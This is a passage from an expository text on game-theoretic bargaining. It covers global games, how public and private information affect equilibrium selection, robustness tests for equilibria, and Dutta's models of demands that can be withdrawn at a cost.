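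As Ui explains, both routes work because a player near the margin thinks the other player is about equally likely to take either action, and this belief is enough to make the player choose the risk-dominant action. When the shocks are independent and very large, the other player has a nearly even chance of receiving a shock that makes a given action dominant for them. When the shocks are highly correlated, the other player's shock is about as likely to be above the player's own as below it. Small independent shocks produce neither kind of belief. Ui also describes a related link that Carlsson and van Damme had already noted. As the individual part of each payoff shock shrinks, the result is a global game if the shocks also have a common part that remains, and purification if they have no common part.

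### When the same news makes both sides tougher

Correlation helps in these examples because a shock that encourages player 1 to ask for more also encourages player 2 to ask for less. Other shocks may encourage both players to ask for more, such as when two countries learn that a disputed oil field is richer than they thought.

Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, study this situation in a game of chicken, where each side wants to be aggressive if the other will back down. Each side loses c if both are aggressive, and a side that backs down while the other is aggressive loses d, which is less than c. Each side's hostility, which only that side knows, is the sum of a shock common to both sides and an individual shock of size ε. With uniform distributions, they prove there is a single equilibrium if ε is greater than 2(c − d), and several if ε is less than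 (c − d)/8 and the sides are nearly alike. Correlation between the sides' hostility works against uniqueness in this game because a hostile side expects the other to be hostile too, so it can't count on facing one that is certain to back down.

This is consistent with the theorem of Carlsson and van Damme, even though the theorem covers every game with two players and two actions. Suppose that in a symmetric bargaining game each player demands 60 or 40, and pressure from home adds b to each player's payoff from demanding 60. At either split, the player with 60 would lose 20 + b by asking for less, and the player with 40 would lose 40 − b by asking for more. The product of these losses is therefore the same at both splits for every value of b. Neither split is risk-dominant, so the theorem makes no prediction, however accurately the players observe b.

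The tie depends on the game's symmetry. In the game with the splits 60:40 and 30:70, the same pressure gives products of (30 + b)(40 − b) and (30 + b)(30 − b). The first is larger whenever both splits are equilibria, so accurate private signals of b still select 60:40. Baliga and Sjöström also find that a publicly known difference can restore uniqueness. If one side is known to be sufficiently more hostile, the other becomes cautious, which makes the hostile side bolder. Whether uncertainty selects one outcome therefore depends on which way shared news pushes each side, as well as on how closely the two sides' information is correlated.

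### Private values in sealed-bid trade

In many negotiations, the private information is large and lasting. A buyer knows what a house is worth to her and a seller knows the least he would take, but neither ever learns the other's figure. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) models such a sale with sealed offers. In the version in *The sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), the two trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, at a price halfway between the bids.

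Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, the buyer bids two thirds of her value plus about 8.3, and the seller asks for two thirds of his cost plus 25. They trade when her value exceeds his cost by at least 25, which captures about 84 percent of the possible gains from trade.

In another equilibrium, everyone expects a price of 50. Buyers who value the house at more than 50 bid exactly 50, sellers with costs below 50 ask for exactly 50, and the rest make offers that don't lead to trade. Nobody can do better by changing their offer, and the equilibrium captures 75 percent of the gains from trade. Any other price between 0 and 100 also gives an equilibrium in this way, though a price of 90 captures only 27 percent of the gains.

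Leininger, Linhart and Radner (1989), in *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information*, found two uncountable families of equilibria in the uniform case. Offers vary smoothly with the private values in one family and move in steps in the other. The equilibria range in efficiency from zero to the best that any trading rule can achieve with this private information. They found similar results for other independent distributions, and concluded that the mechanism might still be useful if real bargainers stick to straight-line strategies. Subjects in eight experiments reported in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* behaved roughly that way.

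The uncertainty about values is large and independent here, as it was with the bonuses of standard deviation 30, but it doesn't produce a single equilibrium. This is because a large bonus could make one demand dominant, whereas no private value makes a particular bid dominant. A buyer who values the house at 90 would gain from a deal at either 50 or 80, but she should bid 50 if sellers ask for 50, and 80 if they ask for 80. Iterated deletion therefore rules out nothing except bids that could only lose money.

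### Information that both sides see

As the investment game in the previous section showed, good public information can undo the selection in a global game. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Global Games: Theory and Applications*, work out how much is too much in that game. The state t is normally distributed around a publicly known estimate with standard deviation τ, and the private signals have errors with standard deviation σ. There is a single outcome for every value of the public estimate exactly when

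$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^4}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2+\tau^2}{\sigma^2+2\tau^2}\le 2\pi.$$

If τ is 0.2, σ can be as large as about 0.13. If τ is 0.1, the limit is 0.034, and if τ is 0.05, it is 0.009. Each time public uncertainty halves, the private errors must fall to about a quarter. In the 60:40 game with a noisy state, a prior with a standard deviation of 5 guarantees a single outcome if the errors are normal with a standard deviation of up to about 1.35. If a published valuation reduces the prior's standard deviation to 2.5, the limit for the errors falls to about 0.34.

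Multiplicity returns because each partner expects the other's signal to be closer to the public estimate than their own. Suppose both plan to invest only if their signal is above some cutoff. A partner whose signal is at the cutoff is fairly confident that the other will invest if the cutoff is low, and that the other won't if it is high, so either plan can be self-fulfilling.

Public information has an outsized effect even when there is only one equilibrium. Suppose that τ is 0.2, σ is 0.1 and the public estimate is 0.5. If that estimate rises by 0.1, a partner at the switching point would need a private signal about 0.31 lower to remain indifferent. If the news mattered only as evidence about t, it would offset a drop of just 0.025. The rest of the effect comes from how the news changes what each partner expects the other to do. Morris and Shin use this to explain why a public briefing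 moves financial markets more than private briefings with the same content. Similarly, a mediator's figure would have more effect if announced to both sides together than if given to each privately.

Some public information comes from the private signals themselves. Kuhle's *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019) recounts an argument by Angeletos and Werning (2006) that stock prices collect private information and make it public, so more accurate private signals can bring back multiple equilibria. Morris and Shin's bound shows how this can happen. Suppose the price gives a public estimate whose variance is always ten times that of a private signal. The condition for a unique equilibrium then holds only if σ is above about 0.029. Because more accurate private signals also make the price more accurate, following the usual advice to let the noise vanish leads to many equilibria instead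 of one.

Visible policy choices can also make several equilibria possible. George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan showed in 2006 that this happens when a government can take a costly step to deter an attack on its currency, because speculators draw conclusions from whether it acts. A firm that stockpiles goods before wage talks gives the union a similar clue.

Players may also have private, slightly noisy information about each other's actions. *Observing Actions in Global Games* (Kuhle 2021) finds that, unlike private information about payoffs, this information does not help to select an outcome once it is precise enough. A player who can see fairly well what the others are doing can match it, whichever equilibrium they are playing. For a negotiator, a reliable leak of the other side's opening demand would matter more than another study of what the deal is worth.

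In *A Global Game with Heterogenous Priors* (2013), by contrast, Kuhle lets players start from different, publicly known estimates of the state. There is one equilibrium if this disagreement is large enough, while greater dispersion in private signals makes several equilibria possible. Two sides that have published conflicting forecasts may therefore be easier to predict than two sides that rely on the same consensus.

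If players can share their signals, what each of them knows after the exchange matters. Mahdavifar, Beirami and colleagues (2015), in *Global Games with Noisy Information Sharing*, let every player send their own reading to the others through a noisy channel. They prove that acting whenever one's estimate of the state passes a fixed threshold is then no longer an equilibrium. Two players can arrive at the same estimate, one from a high reading of their own and a low report from the other side, and the other from a low reading and a high report. The second has more reason to think that the other side is optimistic, so the two should not act alike. The paper establishes a more complicated threshold rule only for sufficiently noisy environments. Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang (2026), in *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning*, reach a related conclusion for agents who share signals with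 their neighbours in a network. If the agents share widely enough, they can all become almost certain of the state, but whether they can coordinate depends on how the available information changes from one agent to the next.

Bargainers, however, have little reason to share their information honestly. Morris and Shin discuss a version of the investment game in which each partner also gets a small benefit whenever the other invests. Each then wants to encourage the other regardless of the truth, so fully truthful announcements are no longer an equilibrium. The 60:40 game has the same problem. If player 2 settles for 40, player 1 gains when he asks for 60 and loses nothing when he asks for 30. So whatever he has observed, he wants her to believe that t is high, and she should ignore his claims unless she can check them.

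### Questions to ask about a negotiation

The right forecast for a wage round, for example, depends on what each side is still unsure about after studying its own figures. If the firm and the union know their own payoffs and have only small, unrelated doubts about each other's, the forecast should include both 60:40 and 30:70. If the doubts are large, it should be a set of frequencies for the possible outcomes, including breakdown. Even that forecast requires that some private circumstances would force a side to make a particular demand, and none would when each side can name any price.

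If the two sides' information overlaps, it also matters how the shared part affects their demands. A fall in orders that makes the firm less willing to concede and the union more willing resembles the state in the global game. A rise in public anger that makes both sides afraid to look weak is different, and it may not settle which of two similar sides gives way.

The analyst should also list everything that both sides will see before they name their demands, such as published accounts, a mediator's figure, a share price or the result of a strike ballot. In the 60:40 game with a noisy state, a single outcome is no longer guaranteed if the standard deviation of the private errors exceeds about one-eighteenth of the variance that remains after the public news. It also matters whether either side can observe the other's preparations, because good information about actions can undo the selection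 even if the case otherwise fits a global game.

Such measurements are hard to make. In slides for a 2007 talk, Morris and Shin raise the criticism that nobody quite knows what the noisy signals correspond to in real life, so it is hard to argue about their relative precision. Their paper of the same year, *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, therefore derives two conditions for uniqueness directly from players' beliefs about each other's beliefs, without mentioning precision. An analyst who can't estimate σ and τ might still be able to ask the negotiators a simpler question: when you are nearly undecided between two demands, how likely do you think the other side is to settle?

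## Payoff noise with three or more demands

Negotiators can usually name many splits, so a method limited to two demands each would be of little use. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extend the global-game argument to any finite number of players and actions. They prove that as the errors in the payoff signals vanish, iterated deletion leaves one strategy for each player, except perhaps at a few isolated signals where behaviour jumps.

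Oyama lists the four assumptions. Payoffs change continuously with the state. Higher states make higher actions more attractive, at a rate that stays above some positive minimum. Each player's lowest action is dominant at one end of the range of states, and the highest is dominant at the other. The last assumption is strategic complementarities, which means the actions can be ordered so that a player's gain from moving from any action to any higher one never falls when the other player moves up.

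The proof compares the highest and lowest strategies that survive deletion, both of which prescribe higher actions at higher signals. It shifts the lowest strategy towards lower signals until it is nowhere below the highest one and just touches it at some signal. With a flat prior, a player's beliefs about the other depend only on the distance between their signals. A player at the touching signal who faces the shifted strategy therefore has the same beliefs about the other's action as a player at a higher signal who faces the original one. The first player's lower signal should make them choose a lower action than the second. But the shifted strategy is at least as high as the highest surviving one, so complementarities imply that the best reply to it should be at least as high too. These conclusions contradict each other unless the shift has length zero, which means the highest and lowest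 strategies are the same.

### When the shape of the errors matters

When each player has more than two actions, the selected outcome can depend on how the errors are distributed. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann (2013), in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, prove that under the four assumptions nothing else about the surrounding model affects the selection, just as in the two-demand game. Two analysts who agree on the bargain may therefore predict different outcomes if they disagree about the distribution of the errors, even when the errors are tiny.

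Frankel, Morris and Pauzner found a counterexample with symmetric payoffs and two players who have four actions each. Counting probabilities shows why the shape of the errors can matter with four actions. Suppose that both players have the same error distribution and move up at the same three switching signals. A player at the third signal cares how likely the other's signal is to be below the second, and how likely it is to be below the first. A player at the second signal cares how likely the other's is to be below the first. These three probabilities depend on only two distances between the switching signals, so once two of the probabilities are fixed, the shape of the errors determines the third.

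For instance, suppose a player at either of the two higher switching signals assigns a 20 percent chance to the opponent's signal being below the next switching signal down. At the highest switching signal, the chance that the opponent's signal is below the lowest one is then about 3.5 percent with uniform errors and about 11 percent with errors from a very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution truncated far from its centre. A player whose best action changes at 7 percent would act differently in the two cases. With three actions each, there are only two switching signals and one distance between them, so any error distribution can produce the same beliefs.

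This fits the known results for two players, which Basteck and colleagues collect. The selection never depends on the errors if one player has only two actions, or if the payoffs are symmetric and both players have three. It can depend on them in asymmetric games with three actions each. With three players whose payoffs differ, it can depend on the errors even if each player has only two actions.

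Larger games can still have noise-independent selection if their payoffs meet certain conditions. One condition generalises the sum of required probabilities from the 60:40 game. A player's required probability for an equilibrium is the lowest probability they must assign to the others playing their parts in order to want to play their own, whatever the others might do instead. If these probabilities add up to less than one, a game with complementarities selects that equilibrium for every error distribution. For 60:40, they are 1/2 and 3/7, which add up to 13/14.

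A second kind of condition uses a potential, a single function of the players' actions that captures every player's incentives. Morris and Ui (2004), in *Generalized Potentials and Robust Sets of Equilibria*, define a weighted potential: when one player changes action, that player's gain equals the change in the function times a positive constant for that player. The 60:40 game has a weighted potential, with constants of 60 for player 1 and 70 for player 2. The function is largest at 60:40, the selected split, where it equals 4/7. It equals 1/2 at 30:70, 1/14 when both players make their lower demand, and 0 when both make their higher one.

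Frankel, Morris and Pauzner need only a weaker version, called a local potential. If each player's payoff is also concave in their own action, so that each step up adds less than the last, the actions that maximise the local potential are selected however the errors are distributed. Oyama generalises this result.

Basteck and colleagues instead break a large game into smaller ones. If the actions can be split into successive ranges, and the selection in each range points towards the same outcome, that outcome is also the selection in the whole game. Their example has three lenders who can each keep their money, for a payoff of 1, or lend it to a firm without security. Lending pays 0 if nobody else lends, 2/3 if one other does and 2 if both do. At the switching signal, a lender gives each of the three cases a probability of one third, so lending is worth 8/9 on average. This is less than the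 payoff from keeping the money, so the firm gets nothing.

Suppose the firm also offers secured loans. Against lenders who either keep their money or make secured loans, a secured loan is worth 10/9, compared with 1 for keeping the money. Against lenders who make secured or unsecured loans, an unsecured loan is worth 14/9 and a secured one 13/9. Secured loans therefore beat keeping the money, and unsecured loans beat secured ones, so all three lenders now make unsecured loans, even though an unsecured loan pays no more than before when the others keep their money. Leaving out an option because nobody will end up choosing it can therefore produce the wrong answer. The same could happen when a bargaining analyst reduces a long list of possible demands to two.

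### Demands of 30, 50 and 70

Suppose each player can demand 30, 50 or 70 from a pie of 100. The three exact divisions, 30:70, 50:50 and 70:30, are all equilibria. The table shows player 1's gain from raising his demand by one step.

| Player 1's change | Player 2 demands 70 | Player 2 demands 50 | Player 2 demands 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From 30 to 50** | −30 | +20 | +20 |
| **From 50 to 70** | 0 | −50 | +20 |

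If player 2 demands 70, player 1 gains 0 by raising his demand from 50 to 70, because the talks fail either way. If she demands 50, his gain is −50, because the higher demand loses him an agreement. If her demand is low enough to be compatible with 70, his gain is +20. The gain falls and then rises as player 2 becomes more accommodating, which violates the complementarities assumption.

Reordering player 2's demands doesn't help, because the second row rises or falls steadily only if her demand of 70 comes between the other two, while the first row does so only if 70 comes at one end. Any three exact divisions that give both players something produce the same conflict, so the theorem does not cover the demand game once both players can choose among three such divisions.

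The game with two demands each avoids the problem that arises with three or more. Each player's gain from switching demands takes only two values, so it cannot rise and then fall, and no opposing demand makes both of a player's demands fail. Player 1's gain from asking for 60 instead of 30 is −30 if player 2 asks for 70 and +30 if she asks for 40. Player 2's gain from asking for 40 instead of 70 is −30 if player 1 asks for 30 and +40 if he asks for 60. If 60 and 40 count as the higher actions, both gains rise with the other player's action.

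Other extensions of the theorem don't cover the three-demand game either. *Monotone Global Games* (Hoffmann and Sabarwal, 2018) allows some players to respond to higher actions with higher ones and others to respond with lower ones, and it requires only one dominance region. But each player's gain from a higher action must still move in one direction as the others' actions rise, and in the three-demand game it doesn't. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* proves uniqueness for games where a higher action by one player makes the others prefer lower ones, but only when each player has two actions.

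Noise might select a single split even where the theorem does not apply, so an example is useful. Let the state t add t to player 1's payoff for each step up in his demand, and t to player 2's payoff for each step down in hers, whether or not they agree. The dominant demands are 70 for player 1 and 30 for player 2 when t is above 50, and 30 and 70 when t is below −50. The example satisfies all the theorem's assumptions except complementarities. Suppose again that the prior is flat and the errors are at most 1.

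In one equilibrium, the players demand 70 and 30 at signals above about 3.3, 50 each between about −3.3 and 3.3, and 30 and 70 at lower signals. These cut-offs are close to the states where 50:50 stops being risk-dominant against the neighbouring split.

In another equilibrium, nobody demands 50. The players switch directly from 30:70 to 70:30 at signals close to zero. Player 1 expects player 2 to ask for 30 or 70. A demand of 50 succeeds only if she asks for 30, and in that case a demand of 70 would have succeeded too. So 50 is never player 1's best reply, and the same reasoning applies to player 2.

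If t is 2, the players agree on 50:50 in the first equilibrium and on 70:30 in the second. Both equilibria remain as the errors get smaller, with slightly different switching signals. So at least in this natural version of the game, vanishing payoff noise does not select a single split. The 50:50 split is risk-dominant against each of the others in the game without noise, but with three or more demands this no longer predicts the outcome.

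The condition on required probabilities gives a partial result without complementarities. Kajii and Morris prove that in any finite game, an equilibrium is robust, in the sense of the previous section, if the required probabilities add up to less than one. For 50:50 in the game with demands of 30, 50 and 70, the worst case for player 1 is that player 2 asks for 70 whenever she doesn't ask for 50. He then prefers 50 to the safe 30 only if the probability that she asks for 50 is at least 3/5. The same is true for her, so the probabilities add up to 6/5 and the theorem doesn't apply.

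With possible demands of 10, 50 and 90, asking for 50 is a player's best choice if the other player asks for 50 with a probability of at least 4/9. The two players' thresholds add up to 8/9, which is less than 1, so the 50:50 split is robust. This result depends on how far apart the demands are, because closer demands raise the thresholds. If the players can name any whole number, asking for 50 instead of 49 is safe only if the other player asks for 50 with a probability of at least 98 percent.

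Potentials don't offer a simple way to solve the three-demand game, because no weighted potential exists, not even the Nash product, which is the obvious candidate. A weighted potential needs one pair of player weights for the whole table. Those weights would have to be in the ratio 7:5 where player 1 asks for 50 or 70 and player 2 asks for 30 or 50, but 5:7 where the players' demands are swapped.

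### When both must name the same split

Some negotiations require identical demands, not just compatible ones. For example, two parties might have to sign the same text, with no deal if their versions differ. If there are only two possible texts, the two-demand theorem applies. A player who deviates alone loses their whole share, so the risk-dominant text is the one with the larger Nash product.

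With three texts A, B and C, complementarities fail again because no single ordering of the texts fits every comparison. A player gains from naming A instead of B if the other player names A, loses if the other names B, and is unaffected if the other names C, so C would have to be the middle action. The same comparison between A and C would require B to be in the middle.

The theorem of Kajii and Morris still gives a test for robustness. In this game, the required probabilities add up to less than one exactly when the Nash product of a split exceeds the product of the best shares each player could get from the other splits. If the alternatives to 50:50 are 80:20 and 90:10, player 1's best alternative is 90 and player 2's is 20. Their product is 1800, which is less than 50 × 50 = 2500, so 50:50 is robust. If the alternatives are 70:30 and 30:70, the product is 70 × 70 = 4900, so 50:50 fails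 the test. It might still be robust, because the test is sufficient but not necessary. A split can pass only if at least one player would get less from every other split.

For games where no single equilibrium passes, Morris and Ui offer a weaker prediction by asking whether every nearby game has an equilibrium close to some member of a set. In one of their examples, two players each choose among three actions. If both choose from the first two, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. The one who succeeds earns 3 and the other earns 2. If both choose the third action, each earns 1, and under any other combination they earn nothing. Both choosing the third action is the only strict equilibrium, but their method selects the block formed by the first two actions, without picking a single combination within it. A bargaining theory of this kind might predict a range of splits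 instead of one.

### Other ways to be almost certain of the payoffs

A global game is one of many ways to add slight uncertainty. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, study what happens if the analyst allows all of them. An action is rationalisable if it survives iterated deletion of actions that are never a best reply. Their theorem implies that for any rationalisable action, some slight change in the players' beliefs makes it the only rationalisable one.

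A player has a first-order belief about the payoffs, a second-order belief about the payoffs and the other player's first-order belief, and so on without end. Two situations differ only slightly if the players' beliefs nearly agree up to some high order, even if the beliefs differ completely beyond it. Weinstein and Yildiz justify this definition by arguing that a researcher can find out only so much about what people think others think.

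Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game of 1989 illustrates the theorem, and the same construction works for the bargain with splits 60:40 and 30:70. The state t in the earlier table is now equally likely to be 0 or −50, and player 1 learns which. If it is 0, his computer sends player 2 a message, her computer confirms it, his confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a one-half chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange.

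At t = −50, asking for 30 is dominant for player 1. If player 2 receives no message, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that t = −50. Asking for 70 is then worth at least 80 to her, so she asks for 70. If player 1 has sent one message and heard nothing back, he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it never arrived, in which case she asks for 70. Asking for 60 would earn him at most 20, so he asks for 30. If player 2 has received only one message, she thinks there is a 2/3 chance that player 1 has heard nothing back and so asks for 30. Asking for 70 is then worth at least 46.7 to her, more than the safe 40. The same argument applies after each further message, so the players choose 30:70 however many messages arrive.

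After twenty messages, both know that t is 0, each knows that the other knows, and so on through many layers. If the other possible state had been +50, the same reasoning would have led to 60:40 after any number of messages. An analyst who could check only the first ten layers of beliefs could not tell the two cases apart.

With demands of 30, 50 and 70, every demand is a best reply to some demand, so all of them are rationalisable. The theorem therefore applies to all nine pairs of demands, including those that aren't equilibria. For some beliefs very close to certainty about the payoffs, both players ask for 70 and the talks fail, because each has good reason to expect the other to settle for 30.

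The only predictions that survive every slight change in beliefs are therefore those that hold for all rationalisable actions. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that refinements add nothing by this standard. They also prove that situations with a single rationalisable action are typical, in the sense that every situation with several has one arbitrarily close to it. The analyst can always hope that learning more about the players' beliefs would lead to one answer, but can't know in advance which.

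These results depend on a richness condition, which requires every action of every player to be strictly dominant in some possible state. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, objects that this amounts to dropping all common knowledge about payoffs, which is unnecessarily demanding in many settings. In the plain demand game, where players care only about their own shares, no demand is ever strictly dominant, because every demand yields the same payoff when the other player claims the whole pie. The condition therefore fails if everyone knows that only shares matter. It is easier to defend when delegates might be under secret orders to demand exactly 50 or exactly 70.

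### Why the robustness results don't conflict

Carlsson and van Damme's two-by-two theorem selects 60:40. Kajii and Morris's test classifies 60:40 as robust, but not 30:70. Yet the e-mail construction makes 30:70 the only outcome in a situation that looks almost the same. All three results are correct because they allow different changes to the game.

Kajii and Morris measure closeness before anyone receives information. At that stage, it must be almost certain that the payoffs are the original ones and that each player will know this about their own payoffs. The e-mail game is far from the original game by this measure, because the original state has a prior probability of only one half. Weinstein and Yildiz measure closeness after the information has arrived, when players who have exchanged twenty messages have ruled out the other state.

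An example with a row of states shows how much the prior matters. In the first state, player 1 has orders to ask for 30 whatever happens, and in all the others the payoffs are the original ones. Player 2 can't tell the first state from the second, player 1 can't tell the second from the third, and so on alternately. For the demands of 30 and 70 to spread along the row, player 2 must always put a probability of at least 4/7 on the earlier of the two states she can't tell apart, so the later one can be at most three quarters as likely. Player 1 needs a probability of at least one half, so for him the later state can be at most as likely as the earlier one. The probability of a state therefore falls by at least a quarter every two steps, and the whole row can be at most seven times as likely as its first state. This means the orders must have a prior probability of at least 1/7.

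If player 1 is ordered to ask for 60, the required probabilities are 3/7 and 1/2, so the states can now become a third more likely every two steps. After about eighty steps, the orders can be as unlikely as one in a million and still force 60:40 everywhere. A tiny doubt can therefore spread the risk-dominant split through the whole game, whereas the other split requires a large one.

The general proof of Kajii and Morris considers players who each believe, with at least the required probability, that the payoffs are the original ones, that the others believe this, and so on. If the required probabilities add up to less than one, these beliefs are almost certain to hold whenever the original payoffs are almost certain beforehand, however the players get their information. If they add up to one or more, this result fails for some information structure.

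The two papers also have different requirements. A robust equilibrium must have a counterpart in every nearby game, though that game may have other equilibria too. Weinstein and Yildiz need only one nearby situation in which a given action is the only one that survives. Even a strict equilibrium that is a game's only Nash equilibrium can fail to be robust, as Kajii and Morris show with a three-player example. They also show that with independent signals, or with a fixed bound on the number of states, every strict equilibrium would be robust. That would include 30:70, which fits the earlier finding that both splits remain equilibria when doubts are small and unrelated.

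The right standard for a negotiation depends on where the two sides' beliefs come from. When a company is sold, each side may hire a known valuation firm with a known record of errors. The analyst can describe that process and has a reason to exclude e-mail-like structures. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that measuring closeness beforehand is important in such cases. They have in mind situations with no stage before the beliefs form, where a model's prior is only a device for describing what people already believe. Two governments that have suspected each other for decades are closer to this second case, so the analyst would need direct evidence about what each side expects the other to demand.

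## Bargaining in which a demand can be withdrawn at a cost

When each player has three or more possible demands, noisy signals of the payoffs can leave several splits in equilibrium. A model can still let the players name any demand if the noise acts only at a later stage, where each has two actions. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, builds such a model on the fact that a party to public negotiations can usually withdraw a demand but loses something by doing so. For example, a head of government who backs down may lose votes.

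### The game that follows a clash

In the first stage, two players simultaneously demand shares of a pie of 100. If the demands total 100 or less, each player gets their demand plus half of anything left over. If they total more, each player then chooses between sticking to their demand and accepting what the other's demand leaves. A player who accepts pays a cost k. If both stick, both get zero. If both accept, each gets what the other left them plus half of the remainder, minus k.

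Suppose player 1 has demanded 60 and player 2 has demanded 70, so he has left her 40 and she has left him 30. If both accept, another 30 remains, and each gets 15 of it. When both face the same cost, the second stage is this game:

| | Player 2 accepts | Player 2 sticks |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 accepts** | 45 − k, 55 − k | 30 − k, 70 |
| **Player 1 sticks** | 60, 40 − k | 0, 0 |

Suppose the cost is 10. If player 1 sticks, player 2 gets 30 by accepting and nothing by sticking, so she accepts. If player 2 sticks, player 1 gets 20 by accepting, so he accepts. A player who expects the other to accept gets more by sticking than by accepting. There are therefore two pure equilibria, and in each, one player sticks and the other accepts.

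The same is true at any cost below 30. At a cost between 30 and 40, accepting would leave player 1 with less than zero, so he sticks whatever player 2 does, and she accepts. Above 40, both players stick and the talks fail.

### Why known costs allow almost anything

In Dutta's model, the players know only how likely each cost is when they make their demands, and they learn the actual cost after a clash. If they learn it exactly, the theory doesn't determine who backs down when the cost is low, so a modeller can assume whatever outcome supports the demands he wants to explain.

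Take an extreme case in which the shared cost is either zero or more than 100, with probability q of being high. Both players demand the whole pie. If the cost turns out to be zero, player 1 sticks and player 2 accepts, whatever they demanded. Player 2 gets nothing, but a lower demand would not help her, because player 1 would still stick. Player 1 gets 100 whenever the cost is zero and can't improve on that. So these demands are an equilibrium, and the talks fail whenever the cost is high. (Dutta's proposition gives the probability of failure as q², which is correct for independent costs, but with a shared cost his strategies produce q.)

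If the costs are independent and q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. Suppose the players were about to agree on an exact division. A player could instead demand 100, get all of it when only their own cost is high, and fall back on their original share when their own cost is zero. This deviation is profitable unless the player's original share is at least 100(1 − q). With q = 0.2, each player would need at least 80 of the 100 available, which is impossible.

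Disagreement can persist even when intermediate costs are possible. In another of Dutta's examples, the shared cost can take any value from zero to above 100 and is below 25 nine times out of ten. Both players demand 75. One backs down at the lowest costs, the other backs down at higher costs up to 25, and the talks fail above 25. Player 1 expects more than 30 and player 2 more than 37.5, while either would get only 25 by making a compatible demand. Neither wants to demand slightly less, because the players expect whoever does so to back down at low costs.

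### A shared cost seen with a small error

If each player sees the shared cost with a small private error after a clash, the second stage becomes a global game. In the clash between 60 and 70, the deletion starts from costs between 30 and 40, where player 1 sticks and player 2 accepts. A player 1 who sees a cost of 29 would get about 1 by accepting if player 2 sticks. He sticks if he thinks there is at least a 1/45 chance that she will accept, and she may well have seen a cost above 30, where she would accept. His sticking makes her more willing to accept at slightly lower costs too, and the same reasoning then repeats further down.

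For the deletion to stop, there would have to be a cost near which both players are indifferent. Player 1 is indifferent if he thinks player 2 will accept with probability (30 − k)/45. Player 2 is indifferent if she thinks player 1 will stick with probability (15 + k)/55. As in the two-demand game, the two probabilities at the switching signals must add up to one when the errors are tiny:

$$\frac{30-k}{45}+\frac{15+k}{55}=1,\qquad k=-15.$$

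A cost can't be negative, so the deletion never stops, and Player 2, who made the higher demand, backs down at every cost below 40. This is also the risk-dominant outcome. With a cost of 10, for example, the product of the deviation losses is 25 × 30 = 750 when Player 2 backs down and 25 × 20 = 500 when Player 1 does.

The same holds for other clashes if the gap between the demands is large enough relative to the errors. The player with the higher demand ends up with either nothing or what the other player left minus a cost. That player would have done better to demand what the other left in the first place, so such clashes can't be part of an equilibrium.

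A different argument rules out clashes between nearly equal demands. Each player could have avoided the clash by demanding only what the other left. Both prefer the clash only if their demands together exceed the pie by at least the average cost (counting costs above 100 as 100), because a clash destroys at least that much on average. Both demands must then be well above 50. But then one of the players can cut their demand to 50, which makes it clearly the lower of the two, and the other will back down whenever the cost is below 50.

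Dutta concludes that the talks never fail in equilibrium if the errors are small enough and the players don't randomise over their demands. This holds for any smooth distribution of the shared cost that gives some weight to every value from zero to above 100.

The theorem rules out failure but doesn't select a split. If the proposed division is 60:40, player 2 could ask for 59 instead and still be demanding less than player 1, so player 1 would back down at any cost below 41. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 120, that happens only about a third of the time, and player 2 would get about 20 on average instead of 40. No other demand between 40 and 60 does much better. With this spread of costs, every exact division that gives each player at least 21 is an equilibrium.

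If the cost is instead below 20 with 95 percent probability and almost always above 100 otherwise, asking for 59 gives her about 56 on average, so 60:40 is no longer an equilibrium. The smaller share must be at least about 48.7. The prediction is therefore close to 50:50 when the cost of backing down is usually low, and much less precise when it is usually high.

### Costs that differ

The two sides often face different costs of withdrawing a demand. Dutta's example is the dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. Neither side could foresee which way the public would lean. Hazare turned out to have enormous support, which made it costly for him to retreat, and the government eventually backed down.

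Suppose player 1's cost is k₁ and player 2's is k₂ in the clash between 60 and 70, and that both are low enough for either player to back down. Comparing the products of losses shows that player 2 backs down if

$$k_2<3.3+1.22\,k_1.$$

If his cost of backing down is 10, she backs down when hers is below about 15.6, and otherwise he does. If she had demanded 65 instead of 70, the threshold would have been about 12.4. A lower demand is therefore more likely to succeed, but she gets less when it does.

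When the players' costs are independent, Dutta assumes that they follow risk dominance after a clash. He states that small errors would lead to the same outcome but omits the proof, so this part has less support than the result for a shared cost. He finds that if each player's cost is at least as likely to exceed any given level as it would be under a uniform distribution, disagreement can't occur in equilibrium and 50:50 is an equilibrium. High costs discourage large demands because both players may be unable to retreat.

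When costs are usually low, disagreement can return. In Dutta's numerical example, the costs average about 12 and both players demand 59.85. The talks fail only if both costs exceed 40.15, which happens about once in 100,000 negotiations. The larger loss is the cost to the player who backs down, which averages about 7.6. The example disproves a general claim of efficiency, but it hardly explains why strikes or wars happen.

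Disagreement is much more persistent in two earlier models. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford 1982), each player learns only their own cost of withdrawing after the demands are made, and bargaining can fail in every equilibrium if high costs are unlikely enough. In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, whether a player can retreat is random, with probabilities that don't depend on the demands, and both players demand the whole pie.

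### Known costs that rise with the concession

A separate model in Dutta (2012), *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, does select a split without any noise. Both players know the costs from the start, and the cost grows with the amount conceded. In the simplest case, player 1 incurs a cost of k₁ for each point by which he falls short of his demand, and player 2 incurs a cost of k₂ per point.

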